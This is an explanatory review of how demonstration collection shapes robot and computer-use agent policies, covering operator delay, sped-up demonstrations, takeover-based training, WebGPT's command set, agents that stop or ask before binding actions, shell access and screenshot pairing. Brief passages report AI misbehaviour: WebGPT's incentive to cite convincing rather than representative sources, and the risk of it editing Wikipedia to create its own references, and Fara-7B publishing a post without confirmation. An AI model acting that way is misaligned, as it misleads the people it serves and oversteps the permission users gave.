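One experiment in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* connects slow, roundabout demonstrations to the resulting policies. The robot had to pick up and place a block with its right arm, then repeat this with its left. The team trained four policies on 100 demonstrations each, of which 0, 20, 50 or 80 included pauses and detours. The demonstrations with pauses and detours had wrist paths 33% longer on average than the clean ones, and about 1.8 times the jerk. They also averaged 1.6 single-arm pauses longer than 0.3 seconds, compared with 1.1 in the clean ones.

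| Share of demonstrations with detours | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path in demonstrations (m) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Wrist path of policy (m) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Jerk in demonstrations (rad/s³) | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 5.46 |
| Jerk of policy (rad/s³) | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| Policy's time to final release (s) | 25.3 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 32.6 |

From the first column to the last, the average path grew by 0.215 m in the demonstrations and by 0.194 m in the policy's own runs (the table rounds these lengths). The policy therefore kept

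$$\frac{0.194}{0.215}\approx 90\%$$

of the added distance. For jerk, the same calculation gives (4.21 − 3.23) / (5.46 − 3.29), or about 45%. Nearly half of the 29% increase in the policy's completion time was already there when only 20 of the 100 demonstrations had detours, although a single policy per mixture is thin evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

The evidence that policies copy pauses is less clear. Across the four policies, brief slowdowns per ten runs numbered 24.0, 23.3, 37.0 and 32.0, which is not a steady rise. Hesitation appeared in other forms. Direction reversals roughly tripled, from 3.2 to 10.0, and each metre of path contained more peaks in speed (19.1, up from 10.8). Speed also matched less well between the end of one action chunk and the start of the next. Relative to the speed before the join, the mismatch was 0.36 for the clean policy, 0.58 with 20% detours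 and 0.78 with 80%. The team suspects that pauses attach conflicting actions to similar situations, which makes successive chunks inconsistent.

The detours in this experiment stand in for the effects of a poor interface. The team did not produce them by adding delay to the controls, and nobody has yet varied the delay, recorded the demonstrations and compared the resulting policies. Separate tests have shown that delay makes people overshoot, wait and correct, and that policies reproduce most of the extra path in their demonstrations. Together, these results suggest that delay harms policies, which is enough reason to fix a slow loop, but they are not enough to predict how much worse a policy will be for each added 100 ms.

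A success label is too coarse for a team checking its own data. Comparing each demonstration's path length and duration with those of the best demonstrations of the same task will reveal detours that a smoothness measure may miss.

### Matching delays when the policy runs

The robot that runs the policy also has delays, which may differ from those during collection. The difference is greatest for demonstrations recorded without a robot. In *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024), people demonstrate with a hand-held gripper that carries a small camera. The camera records images and motion readings in sync, and software uses the images to measure how far the gripper is open. The person's hand carries out every action immediately. On a robot, the camera, arm and gripper each have their own delay, from a few milliseconds to hundreds.

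Chi and colleagues respond with latency matching, which pairs each camera image with the arm's position when the image was captured. In an invented example, an image is 120 ms old when it arrives, and the arm's position reading is 10 ms old. An arm moving at 50 cm per second travels 5.5 cm in the 110 ms between them, so without matching, the policy would receive a combination of image and position that no demonstration contains. The software therefore keeps a short history of arm positions and supplies the one from 120 ms ago.

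The software must also correct the policy's output for delay. Suppose the image is 120 ms old when the policy starts computing, the policy takes 80 ms to compute its actions, and the arm takes 100 ms to carry out a command. The first new command can then take effect 120 + 80 + 100 = 300 ms after the moment in the image. If the policy predicts actions spaced 100 ms apart, the first three are out of date. The software skips them and immediately sends the action meant for 300 ms.

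Chi and colleagues warn that mismatched timing can cause large drops in performance, especially in fast movements. In their example of tossing an object, the gripper has to open at the right point in the swing. An error of 100 ms would matter much less when placing an object slowly.

Latency matching aligns the machines' timing but can't remove a delay that is already part of the operator's behaviour. If the video is 150 ms old and the operator takes 200 ms to react, each command responds to what the camera captured 350 ms earlier. If the recorder pairs that command with the current image, the policy learns to respond with the same delay.

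### Why policies work at the operator's pace

Suppose an operator moves the gripper at 10 cm per second and the software records ten actions a second. Each action is then a 1 cm step. The policy learns to predict 1 cm steps and the robot executes ten of them a second, so it also moves at 10 cm per second, even if its motors could go much faster.

Experience only partly solves this. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue et al., 2025) reports that even people with more than 100 hours of practice could not control robot arms as fluently as their own hands. It attributes this to the obstructed view, the missing sense of touch, the difference between human and robot bodies, and equipment delay.

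Guo and colleagues sped up ACT, a widely used policy that predicts action chunks, by skipping every other action when it ran. Average success across eleven simulated tasks fell from 70% to 62%. (The paper prints 77% and 69%, which match the sum of the eleven results divided by ten instead of eleven.) At higher speed the arm lags further behind its commands, so the policy encounters situations that differ from its training data.

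### Speeding up the demonstrations or the robot

Guo and colleagues instead speed up the demonstrations and train on the faster versions. They assume that people act consistently when precision matters and more casually when it doesn't. An ordinary policy, trained on the original data, predicts many possible actions for each recorded moment. When these predictions agree, the software treats the movement as precise and speeds it up only a little, but it removes more of the intermediate steps when they vary. It keeps every camera image as a possible starting point, so the faster data still cover the same situations.

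Average success on the eleven tasks rose to 74%, and the robot worked 2.1 times as fast. Success may have risen because the policy made fewer decisions per task, which gave errors fewer chances to build up. In two of the tasks, uniformly speeding up the demonstrations twofold was enough to produce most of the gain in success. Success rates were 72% and 21% with the original data, 80% and 27% with uniform speed-up, and 81% and 30% with the full method. The full method mainly added speed, with attempts 28% and 38% shorter than under uniform speed-up. A uniform threefold speed-up lowered success to 47% and 7%.

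On a real two-armed robot, the method cut average completion times by a factor of 1.6 to 2.8 across five tasks. ACT policies succeeded in 89 of 160 attempts with the faster data and 76 with the original data. Diffusion policies succeeded in 114 with the faster data and 100 with the original. The benefit was clearest when a conveyor belt carrying bags to scan ran at double speed. The diffusion policy succeeded on 7 of 30 bags when trained on normal demonstrations and 27 when trained on faster ones.

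*SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves the demonstrations at their original speed and makes the robot execute the policy faster. The policy predicts the positions the arm reached rather than the commanded ones, which were ahead of the arm by an amount that suited only the original speed. A stiff controller then tracks the predicted positions closely. The system slows down when the gripper is about to open or close, or when the path becomes complicated. It also steers each new chunk of actions to match the end of the previous one, unless the arm has strayed too far from its plan.

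Computation limits the speed. While the policy computes its next chunk, the robot must still have actions left to execute, so each step has to last longer than

$$\delta_{\min}=\frac{\delta_{\text{delay}}}{H^p-H^c}$$

where $\delta_{\text{delay}}$ is the time from requesting an image to receiving the new actions, $H^p$ is the number of predicted steps and $H^c$ is the number used to connect them to the previous chunk. With a delay of 240 ms, 16 predicted steps and 4 connecting steps, a step must last longer than 20 ms. If the demonstrations used 100 ms steps, the robot must stay below five times the original speed, however good its motors are.

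In simulation, the system was 3.2 to 4 times as fast as the demonstrations on three easy tasks, with a success rate within five percentage points of a normal-speed policy's. On a task that required fitting a nut onto a peg, it was only 18% faster because it spent so much time in its slow mode.

The real-robot results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. In ten attempts at each of seven tasks, *SAIL* succeeded 48 times, and a diffusion policy that was simply run faster succeeded 34 times. Neither was compared with a policy at normal speed, so the effect of the extra speed on success is unknown. *SAIL* succeeded in only 40% of attempts at stacking cups and 30% at folding cloth. Its largest speed-up, 3.3-fold, was in wiping a board, where it succeeded 7 times and the sped-up diffusion policy succeeded 9 times. Arachchige and colleagues suspect that the stiff controller could not cope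 with sustained contact at higher speed. Xu and colleagues found that policies lose pressing force when they copy achieved positions, which could also have contributed.

Neither method straightens the path. If the operators took an unnecessary detour, the robot will take the same detour in less time. Guo and colleagues' rule could even limit the speed-up on a detour that everyone makes in the same way, because it treats consistent movement as precise.

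### Taking over from a running policy

DAgger-style training, in which an expert corrects a partly trained policy, adds another timing problem. In one version, a weighted coin toss at each step decides whether the machine follows the expert or the policy. A car trained this way responds to the driver's steering only some of the time. This feels like a delay, and the driver may overcorrect. If the car never follows the driver's commands, the driver gets no feedback on their steering.

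*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore let the person take full control at any time. In the driving experiments, the expert watched the policy, took over by turning the wheel and returned control by pressing a button. Only the stretches under human control went into the training data. The task was to weave between stationary cars, and all methods started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 recorded actions. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further behavioural cloning. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the policy was in control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay had spoiled the experts' corrections, but did not test this directly.

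When an operator grabs a leader arm to take over from a policy, the robot may jump to match the leader's posture. *RoboCopilot* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2025) uses motors to make the leader arms follow the robot while the policy runs, so the operator can take over at any moment and continue from the current posture. In a task that involved moving industrial parts, a policy trained with 20 trajectories, half of them corrected runs, succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% for a policy trained with 20 ordinary demonstrations.

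In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) added touch sensors to the grips, so the operator takes over by touching a grip and returns control by letting go. They gave base policies for eight tasks either 100 more demonstrations or 100 correction trajectories collected over four rounds of running and retraining. Average success rose by 32.7 percentage points with the demonstrations and by 68.3 with the corrections. In one simulated task, opening a fridge and picking up a radio, extra demonstrations lowered success from 39.6% to 30.4%, while corrections raised it to 90.0%. Over the four rounds, the time operators spent in control per attempt fell by 72%.

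The whole procedure did better than extra demonstrations in that comparison, which doesn't separate out the effect of the touch sensors. In the two simulated tasks, a person decided when to take over but a motion planner carried out the correction, so those results don't depend on how well anyone handled the leader arms.

### When the person takes over late

An operator with full control may still act too late, because they are distracted or are waiting to see whether the policy recovers. If a car drifts off the road and the driver brakes just before hitting a tree, a policy trained on the recording learns to brake for trees but not to stay on the road.

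Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured the effect of delayed interventions in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, using HG-DAgger on a simulated humanoid. Another program acted as the expert and took over once the accumulated error passed a threshold, so a higher threshold meant a later takeover. With equal amounts of expert data, the average reward was 4,165 for short delays, 3,714 for medium and 3,343 for long.

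Their remedy also learns from the moments before the takeover. After each takeover, the expert rates how late it came, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (a crash that had happened or was unavoidable). The software then compares short stretches of driving. For example, one stretch might lead to a takeover rated 3, while another leads to no takeover under an expert who would have stepped in at level 2. The accumulated error must have exceeded 3 in the first stretch and stayed below 2 in the second, so the first was worse. If the second expert would have stepped in only at level 4, the error in the second stretch could have been anything up to 4, and the software couldn't tell which stretch was worse.

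A network learns from many such pairs to assign a cost to each action in each situation. An additional training term keeps the costs realistic by adding noise to expert actions and requiring the predicted cost to match the amount of noise. The final policy learns to imitate the expert during takeovers and to avoid high-cost actions everywhere else. It can therefore learn that drifting was a mistake even though nobody demonstrated the correction at that point.

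Zhu and colleagues tested this with human experts in three simple driving simulations. On a motorway, the new method travelled an average of 928 units and crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 510 units and 85% for HG-DAgger. Some of the gain came from extra runs that nobody supervised, in which a crash automatically counted as level 4. Without those runs, the figures were 833 units and 50%. The advantage was smaller on a roundabout, and at an intersection the two methods completed the task about equally often.

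The ratings have to be reasonably accurate. When the software used the level it had asked the expert to aim for instead of the expert's own rating, distance on the motorway fell to 706 units. No one has yet tested the method on a physical robot. But the ratings are easy to record because experts can give them after the session, and a team that already logs takeovers could start collecting them before deciding how to use them.

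## Choosing the commands a person can demonstrate

When demonstrators choose from the same list of commands as a language agent, whoever writes the list decides what the demonstrators can teach. Few experiments have varied the list the way robot researchers have varied control devices, so this section relies more on how particular systems work.

### WebGPT's text browser

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) is an early and unusually well-documented example. The team trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web. Most of the questions came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-3 could already read and write, but it hadn't been trained on the format of the browser's commands, so the team collected demonstrations from people.

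At each step, the model received the question, part of the current page and a few other details as text. It had to reply with one of these commands.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
| Clicked on link | Opens a link on the page |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where some text occurs |
| Scrolled down, Scrolled up | Moves one, two or three steps |
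| Top, Back | Goes to the top of the page or to the previous page |
| Quote | Saves a passage from the page as a reference |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and moves on to writing the answer |
| End: Nonsense, End: Controversial | Stops browsing and skips the answer |

Any other reply did nothing but still counted towards the limit on actions.

Demonstrators used a graphical version of this browser. They generally had the same information and actions as the model, with two exceptions. The first was that the model's text included a summary of its past actions, because it started each step with no memory of earlier ones. The team thought people didn't need to see this summary. However, the summary only partly makes up for the model's lack of memory. A person may act on something they read earlier but didn't quote, which the model can no longer see, and this creates a small observation mismatch.

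The second exception was scrolling. People are used to scrolling one step at a time, so the demonstrators' version had no commands for scrolling two or three steps. Instead, the software merged repeated single scrolls. Suppose a demonstrator scrolls once, reads, scrolls again and finds the right passage. After merging, the training example is "Scrolled down 2", paired with the page as it looked before the first scroll. The model has to choose the distance before seeing the text that made the person stop. The harm is probably small, because a model that scrolls too far can scroll back, but the paper doesn't measure it.

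### Citing and declining as commands

The quote command made citing sources part of the task. The model could write an answer only if it had saved at least one passage, and while writing it saw only the question and the saved passages. This let raters check each claim against a reference instead of researching it themselves. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that training on such ratings encourages the model to pick passages that raters will find convincing, even if those passages don't fairly represent the evidence.

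Demonstrators could decline a nonsensical or controversial question by using recorded commands to end the task. However, these commands did not make WebGPT reluctant to answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of questions under one prompt, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer and was still more truthful overall. The commands may not have fitted these questions, since most are neither nonsensical nor controversial. Demonstrators may also have seldom needed to decline, because the forum's questions are mostly sensible.

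People can also overuse an option that lets them skip a task. In a separate interface for comparing two answers, people could flag a question as meaningless or unsuitable and skip the comparison. The team removed these flags late in the project because it felt that people were using them too often.

WebGPT had no command for asking the questioner what they meant. The researchers asked a version of the model "What does a wedding look like?" and collected 64 answers. Twenty included the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. The researchers suggest that the training data, the search results, the contractors and the research team may all have contributed to this pattern. A person might have asked which country the questioner had in mind, but demonstrators could not show the model how to do that.

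The browser also could not fill in forms, which made it safer. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model with access to forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. Even if no demonstrator did this, the model might do it by chance, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen the behaviour because it rewards whatever leads to highly rated answers. Leaving a command out is therefore safer than relying on demonstrators not to use it.

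### What the WebGPT results measure

The team collected 6,209 demonstrations at about 15 minutes each, or roughly 1,550 hours in total. Five of the project's 56 contractors supplied about half of the combined demonstrations and comparisons. If one of those five tended to stop after the first plausible source, that habit could have noticeably influenced the model.

Raters preferred the best model's answers to the demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time. But this model did more than imitate. It produced 64 answers to each question, and a second model, trained on people's comparisons, picked the best. Raters preferred these selected answers to those of the plain behavioural clone 68% of the time. Assuming that preferences combine like chess ratings, the plain clone's rate against the demonstrators would be

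$$\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{0.56}{0.44}-\ln\frac{0.68}{0.32}\right)\approx 37\%$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts log-odds back into a probability. This is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that imitation alone left the model somewhat worse than the people it copied. More demonstrations helped slowly. Doubling their number raised the model's score by an amount equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons against the earlier version.

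The experiments varied the training method, the amount of data, the size of the model and the number of answers it could choose from, but every version used the same browser and commands. The paper therefore shows that demonstrations through this interface can train a useful agent, but not that giving the person the same information as the model improved the result. The effects of merging scrolls and of the commands for declining are also inferred from the design. The case for the quote command is stronger, because the model had no other way to save a reference.

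### When asking is missing from the list

Later projects recorded people using ordinary desktop software. For *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built AgentNet, a dataset of 22,625 tasks. Its action list has ten kinds of mouse and keyboard action, such as clicking, dragging and typing, plus commands for waiting and for ending the task as a success or failure. It doesn't include a command for asking the user a question. Neither does the list in *ANCHOR* (2026), a method for generating training data for desktop agents.

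A person can still ask a question by email, which the recorder would save as clicks and typing. But if they speak to whoever set the task instead, the recording contains at most a pause, followed by a choice that nothing on the screen explains.

Suppose the task is to book "the Friday flight" and there are two. If the interface lets demonstrators ask which one, eight in ten might do so. If it doesn't, they guess, and about half pick each flight. The policy then learns to pick each flight about half the time. The data would look the same if the demonstrators had known that both flights were acceptable, so no training method could recover their uncertainty from these recordings. Keeping only successful attempts makes this worse by removing the wrong guesses.

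Ending in failure is a poor substitute because it covers several different situations.

| What the person wants to do | What a success-or-failure list allows | Command that would record it |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which flight the user means | Guess, or end in failure | Ask, with the question |
| Get approval before paying | Pay, or end in failure | Confirm, with the proposed action |
| Turn down a harmful request | End in failure | Decline, with the reason |
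| Report that the flight is full | End in failure | Report impossible, with the reason |

An agent trained on such a list may learn to give up at roughly the right moments, but the user won't know whether to supply a date, give permission or try another airline.

### Agents that learned to stop or ask

Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) trained Fara-7B, a small web agent, to stop at critical points. They define a critical point as a binding step that needs the user's permission, such as submitting personal details to complete a purchase, sending a message on the user's behalf or doing something hard to reverse. Fara-7B has no command for asking the user, so it hands back control by ending the task.

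The demonstrators in this project were AI agents, one planning the task and another operating the browser. When the planner detected a critical point, the software disabled all the browsing agent's commands except stopping. The software could have issued the stop automatically, but leaving it to the browsing agent meant that agent had to write its own explanation of why it couldn't continue. Fara-7B then learned the explanation together with the stop.

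Fara-7B stopped before the critical point in 19 of 23 test tasks on replicas of popular websites. In two of the other four, it only marked an email as read, and in a third it liked a post, as the user had requested. In the fourth, it published a post without confirmation. With so few tasks, the true rate of stopping in time could be from about 63% to 93%. The researchers didn't run the original, untrained model on these tasks, so the result doesn't show how much the training changed its behaviour.

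Refusals of harmful requests allow a better comparison. Fara-7B refused 81.9% of 111 harmful web tasks, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an agent built on the same base model, refused 5.4%. On a second set of harmful requests, the figures were 94.2% and 3.8%. The agents differ in all their later training, and Fara-7B had practised on tasks similar to those in the first set. But it had no such advantage on the second set, so the examples of refusing probably made a large difference.

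Fara-7B's training data contained nothing beyond the critical points, so the model had no example of what to do once the user approved. Its successor adds a command, `ask_user_question`, which pauses the task until the user replies. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) again used an AI demonstrator, with another model playing the user. It sorted tasks into eight kinds, according to whether the user had authorised the irreversible step, whether they had given all the task's details, and whether they had supplied the necessary personal information. If the user asks only for "a flight", the agent should request the missing details and then ask for permission before buying. If the user supplies everything needed for a contact form and says to submit it, the agent should do so without pausing. An automated check rejected demonstrations that crossed a critical point without approval.

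Fara-1.5 can therefore continue after approval, which Fara-7B could not. The paper reports that the two models stop at critical points about equally often, but gives no figure. Fara-1.5 has much higher benchmark scores, but these don't show whether it asks good questions, because the software answered every question during the tests with the same fixed reply. That reply told the agent to carry on without inventing information or crossing a critical point.

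*Navi-plus* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that asking helps. Agents often fail when a user leaves out important information. Cheng and colleagues built a dataset of tasks on graphical interfaces that includes follow-up questions and their answers, and found that agents able to ask such questions could fully recover the lost performance. That benefit depends on getting a useful answer, so a team that adds an ask command also has to arrange for someone to reply.

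Another approach keeps the existing commands and gives one of them a second use. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) describes training phone agents on "trap" screens, where important evidence is missing or contradictory and the agent should not continue. In all of these examples, the correct response is to press a system button. Agents also use the same kind of button for ordinary navigation, so someone reading only the action log may not be able to tell whether the agent declined or moved to another screen.

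Teams also need to find situations where asking is appropriate. Nayak, Nazeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GUI agent* that developers usually train agents to complete tasks regardless of the safety implications. Their software starts from one demonstrated task and explores related requests to find those that would lead to screens with sensitive information. A team could give such requests to human demonstrators, who might otherwise rarely encounter a reason to stop.

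### Clicking compared with writing code

Someone who wants to raise the maximum volume in the media player VLC can search its preferences for the setting, or open a terminal and change one number in a configuration file. Both can produce the same result, but an agent needs different commands for each. Some recent command lists include both kinds. The agent in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) can click, run shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), call outside services through an API and ask the user questions, all in the same task.

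In *HybridCUA*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of shell access by training two versions of the same 9-billion-parameter model. One could use only the graphical interface, and the other could also run shell commands. Training began with imitation of recorded attempts, followed by reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores on the 361 desktop tasks of OSWorld, a common benchmark, with the average number of steps in brackets.

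| Stage of training | Clicks and keys only | With shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% (31.6) | 18.4% (22.1) |
| Imitation | 44.2% (26.3) | 46.0% (19.8) |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 50.4% (22.1) | 53.6% (14.0) |

Without training, shell access roughly halved the agent's score. Four other agents also lost between 2.5 and 11.5 percentage points when they gained shell access, and one used the shell for only 0.15% of its steps. An agent therefore needs examples of when and how to use a command, as well as access to it.

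After training, the version with the shell scored 1.8 and 3.2 points higher at the two stages, but these gaps could easily be chance. They come from a single run on 361 tasks, and the standard error of such a difference is up to about 3.7 points. The saving in steps is larger, at 25% after imitation and 37% after reinforcement learning. These experiments support adding a shell more for efficiency than for success.

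Agents trained to imitate only graphical demonstrations scored 43.2%, and those trained only on shell demonstrations scored 31.7%. Demonstrations that mixed the two within a task gave 41.0%, and all three kinds combined gave 46.0%. The combined set was presumably larger, which could explain some of its lead. Even so, the results don't support replacing all clicking with code. The fully trained agent used the shell for most file editing and nearly all checking of results, but mostly used the mouse to adjust layouts and browse web pages.

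The way the commands were written also seemed to matter. In one version, graphical actions and shell commands were two separate tools. In another, the agent sent everything through the shell, including short programs that moved the mouse. With the same recorded attempts, the agent scored 38.8% using separate tools and 46.0% using only the shell. The gap is about twice the standard error, so it is only suggestive.

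AI models produced the recordings in these experiments. Using human demonstrators would be harder, because many people can click through a spreadsheet but can't write a program to edit it. Chen and colleagues used a conversion method that could help. In some graphical recordings, the AI demonstrator had opened a terminal window and typed commands into it. Software replaced the typing with direct shell commands, replayed the whole attempt and kept it only if it still succeeded. Replaying is necessary because a later click may depend on a window that the converted version never opened.

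Code can also remove a natural place to ask for confirmation. A file manager may display a warning before it permanently deletes a folder, whereas a shell command can delete the folder immediately. A demonstrator who reads the warning and cancels gives the agent a useful example, which is missing from demonstrations that use only the shell command. A team that adds shell access should decide which commands require explicit confirmation.

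### Drawing up the list

The first draft of the command set should come from watching people do the tasks. The team can give a few demonstrators a basic set of commands and a box labelled "something else", where they describe what they wanted to do but couldn't. If a need arises in 5% of attempts, about 60 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The most useful entries will often be about how a task ends, because testers who know the expected answer rarely think of asking a question or declining the task.

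Each recurring need that calls for a distinct response from the agent should get its own command. The commands should include asking, confirming and declining, even if they are rarely used, and each of these should have a text field for the question or reason. If the software that runs the finished agent can't deliver a question to a user, the team has to build that feature first. During collection, a second person can play the user and reveal information only when the demonstrator asks for it.

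Demonstrators also need a common rule for when to ask. A simple one is to ask when

$$p\,L>c$$

where $p$ is the chance that a guess is wrong, $L$ is the time needed to undo the mistake and $c$ is the time the question takes. If there are two equally likely flights, rebooking takes 40 minutes and a question takes two, the expected loss from guessing is 20 minutes, so the demonstrator should ask. If the choice is between two fonts and changing the font takes a minute, guessing costs half a minute on average and is better. Irreversible actions need a stricter rule, and confirmation should be compulsory for payments and messages.

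The task set has to include situations that call for each command and similar situations that don't. For example, it could include a flight request with a missing date and the same request with the date included. It could also include a purchase that needs the user's approval and one the user has already approved. Without such pairs, the agent may learn to ask about every flight, or never to ask. The eight kinds of task in *Fara-1.5* are a good starting point for forms and purchases.

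The team can choose between clicks and code by running an existing agent on a sample of tasks with each set of commands. Chen and colleagues did this to label tasks for reinforcement learning, running 16 attempts per task with only the graphical interface, 16 with only the shell and 16 with both. They ranked the three options by success rate and used the number of steps to settle near-ties. The same test can show which tasks justify the extra work of collecting or converting shell demonstrations. It is best to leave out commands that the agent should never use, such as posting publicly, although this offers little protection if a general shell command can do the same thing.

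The demonstrator's commands may look different from the agent's, as they did in WebGPT, but the team should write down every conversion between them. Software should merge several actions into one only where the person didn't need to see the result of one action before choosing the next. This rule usually allows merging three keystrokes in a word, but it rules out merging three scrolls through an unfamiliar page. The team should also settle the names and format of the commands before collection begins. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the action interface shifted two models' scores by more than 50 points, in opposite directions.

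Before the main collection, the team should run a small trial. They can train an agent on the first few hundred demonstrations, test it on new pairs of tasks, and count the necessary questions it failed to ask and the unnecessary ones it asked. An overall success rate can hide both errors, because a task counts as a success even if the agent guessed correctly by luck or asked five needless questions.

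## Turning screen recordings into training steps

WebGPT's demonstrators used a special browser that recorded commands directly. People working in ordinary desktop software produce mouse positions and key presses instead, and a program has to convert these into steps an agent can learn. The program also has to pair each step with a screenshot, and a bad pairing can teach the agent something useless.

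### From raw events to about 19 steps

The AgentNet tool, which Wang and colleagues built for OpenCUA, runs in the background on the demonstrator's own computer. It records the screen, every mouse and keyboard signal, and the accessibility tree, which is a text description of on-screen elements that operating systems provide for screen readers. Afterwards the demonstrator checks the recording, edits it if necessary, describes the goal and uploads the recording.

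In the invented recording below, someone saves a document under the name "report".

| Time | What the tool logs | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1.4 s | No input (the person looks for the button) | None |
| 1.4–2.0 s | 60 mouse positions, from (300, 500) to (820, 40) | Absorbed into the click |
| 2.1 s | Mouse button down, up | Click at (820, 40) |
| 2.1–3.8 s | No input (the dialog opens) | None |
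| 3.8–4.9 s | 12 key events | Write "report" |
| 5.2 s | Enter down, up | Press Enter |
| End | | Terminate with success |

The rules turn 76 events into three steps and add a fourth to end the task. They also merge scrolling in one direction into a single scroll with the total distance, and key combinations such as Ctrl+C into a single hotkey. A real task can produce thousands of events, but the finished recordings average 18.6 steps, partly because the team asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five.

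Merging makes the data small enough to train on and greatly reduces the number of decisions the agent needs to finish a task. The agent sees a few still images instead of the video, so the choice of images matters. Wang and colleagues trained versions of one model with one, three or five recent screenshots as input. Three worked much better than one, while five were little better than three and made the input about 3,000 tokens longer.

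### The cursor leak

The frame recorded at the moment of a click shows the cursor at the position the agent has to predict. In the example, the frame at 2.1 seconds shows it at (820, 40). If clicks are paired with these frames, an agent could get every click in the training data right by finding the cursor and outputting its position, without reading the task or recognising a single button.

When the agent runs, the cursor is wherever its previous action left it. If that is (300, 500), the agent clicks there again. This is causal confusion, as with the dashboard light, so validation on held-out recordings would not reveal the problem. Painting out the cursor would not fully solve it, because many buttons change colour or show a label when the cursor is over them.

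Wang and colleagues avoid the leak by going back to the start of the mouse movement and then searching further back for the last visually distinct frame. In the example, this gives a frame from before 1.4 seconds, with the cursor still at its old position. However, this frame leaves out any screen changes that happen while the mouse is moving. If a submenu opens only when the cursor passes over its heading, the frame doesn't show the item that the person clicked.

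Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Suite*, use a simpler rule when they test agents on recordings. For an action at time $\tau_t$, they take the frame at

$$f_t=\frac{\tau_{t-1}+\tau_t}{2}$$

which is halfway between the previous action and this one. This usually catches the screen before the cursor arrives, but not always. Suppose the previous action was at 0 seconds and the click at 4 seconds. If the person moved to a greyed-out button after one second and waited for it to become active, the frame at 2 seconds shows the cursor on the button. If the click was in a dialog that took three seconds to open, the same frame doesn't show the dialog at all.

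With this precaution, OpenCUA's 32-billion-parameter agent predicted a position within 50 pixels of the recorded one in 37.7% of 1,999 predictions. Nayak and colleagues give no score for frames taken at the click, and Wang and colleagues did not train an agent on such frames for comparison. The mechanism is clear enough to justify avoiding the leak, but nobody has measured how much damage the leak does.

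Typed text can also leak into the image paired with a step. *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop recorder with similar merging rules. In one example, the step is to type "GITHUB" into a search bar, but the paired image already shows "gi" and search suggestions related to GitHub Desktop. This does little harm in their system, which turns recordings into written guidance for a planner. But an agent trained to predict the typed text from that image would already see much of the answer.

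### What merging discards

Merging removes information that most office tasks don't need but some tasks do.

| Discarded | When an agent needs it |
|---|---|
| Hovering | A menu or label appears only under the cursor |
| Hesitation and waiting | A page has to finish loading, or the person was unsure |
| Cursor path | Drawing, handwriting, tracing an outline |
| Timing | Games, video, anything that moves or disappears |
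| Typing corrections | Suggestions appear while the person types |

AgentNet keeps some cursor movements as separate steps, which make up 9% of recorded actions on Windows and macOS and 4.5% on Ubuntu. Not all of these movements are meaningful hovers. Nayak and colleagues found that desktop recordings often contain a movement that only positions the cursor for the click that follows.

AgentNet's training data seems to contain no wait steps. Its action list includes a wait command, but the percentages that Wang and colleagues report for all other recorded actions add up to 100. In the example, the person waited 1.7 seconds for the dialog, but the training data goes straight from the click to the typing. An agent trained only on such recordings has no example of waiting and may start typing before the dialog opens. A simple fix would be to insert a wait step whenever the person paused and the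 screen changed during the pause. A pause with no change on screen is harder to interpret, because the person could have been thinking or away from the computer.

The two endpoints of a drag are often enough for a training step, since someone moving a file into a folder can take any route. *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (2025) cites results for GUI-Drag, which treats a drag as a prediction of two points. One general model recognised only 5% of drag tasks and succeeded in 2.6%, but training on examples of drags closed much of the gap. The more basic requirement is therefore that the recordings include drags.

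Handwriting demonstrations need the full cursor path, because the path forms the writing. *ShowUI-π* (2025) trained a small agent on 20,000 densely recorded cursor trajectories, and the agent could write a curved letter or rotate a puzzle piece and stop at the right angle. No rule could reconstruct those movements from just their start and end points.

Timing matters when the screen changes by itself. *CogArena* (2026), which gives agents psychology experiments designed for people, includes a task with moving dots. The paper points out that an agent receiving one screenshot per step gets no information about how consistently the dots move, however good its vision is. A team recording such a task has to keep several frames per step and give them to the agent.

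Another option is to treat watching as an action. *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms* (2026) lets agents decide how long and how closely to watch, and reports that current models watch either too much or too little. Human recordings could provide examples of how long to watch, but only if the conversion to training steps keeps the pauses.

### Keeping the video and the cursor path

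The safest response to all these losses is to keep the original recording. Nayak and colleagues did this for about 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop applications. They kept roughly 55 hours of video at 30 frames per second, or about 20 seconds per task, and logged clicks, drags, scrolls and key presses to the millisecond. AgentNet has more than twice as many tasks, but Nayak and colleagues report that it was published as about 421,000 screenshots rather than continuous video.

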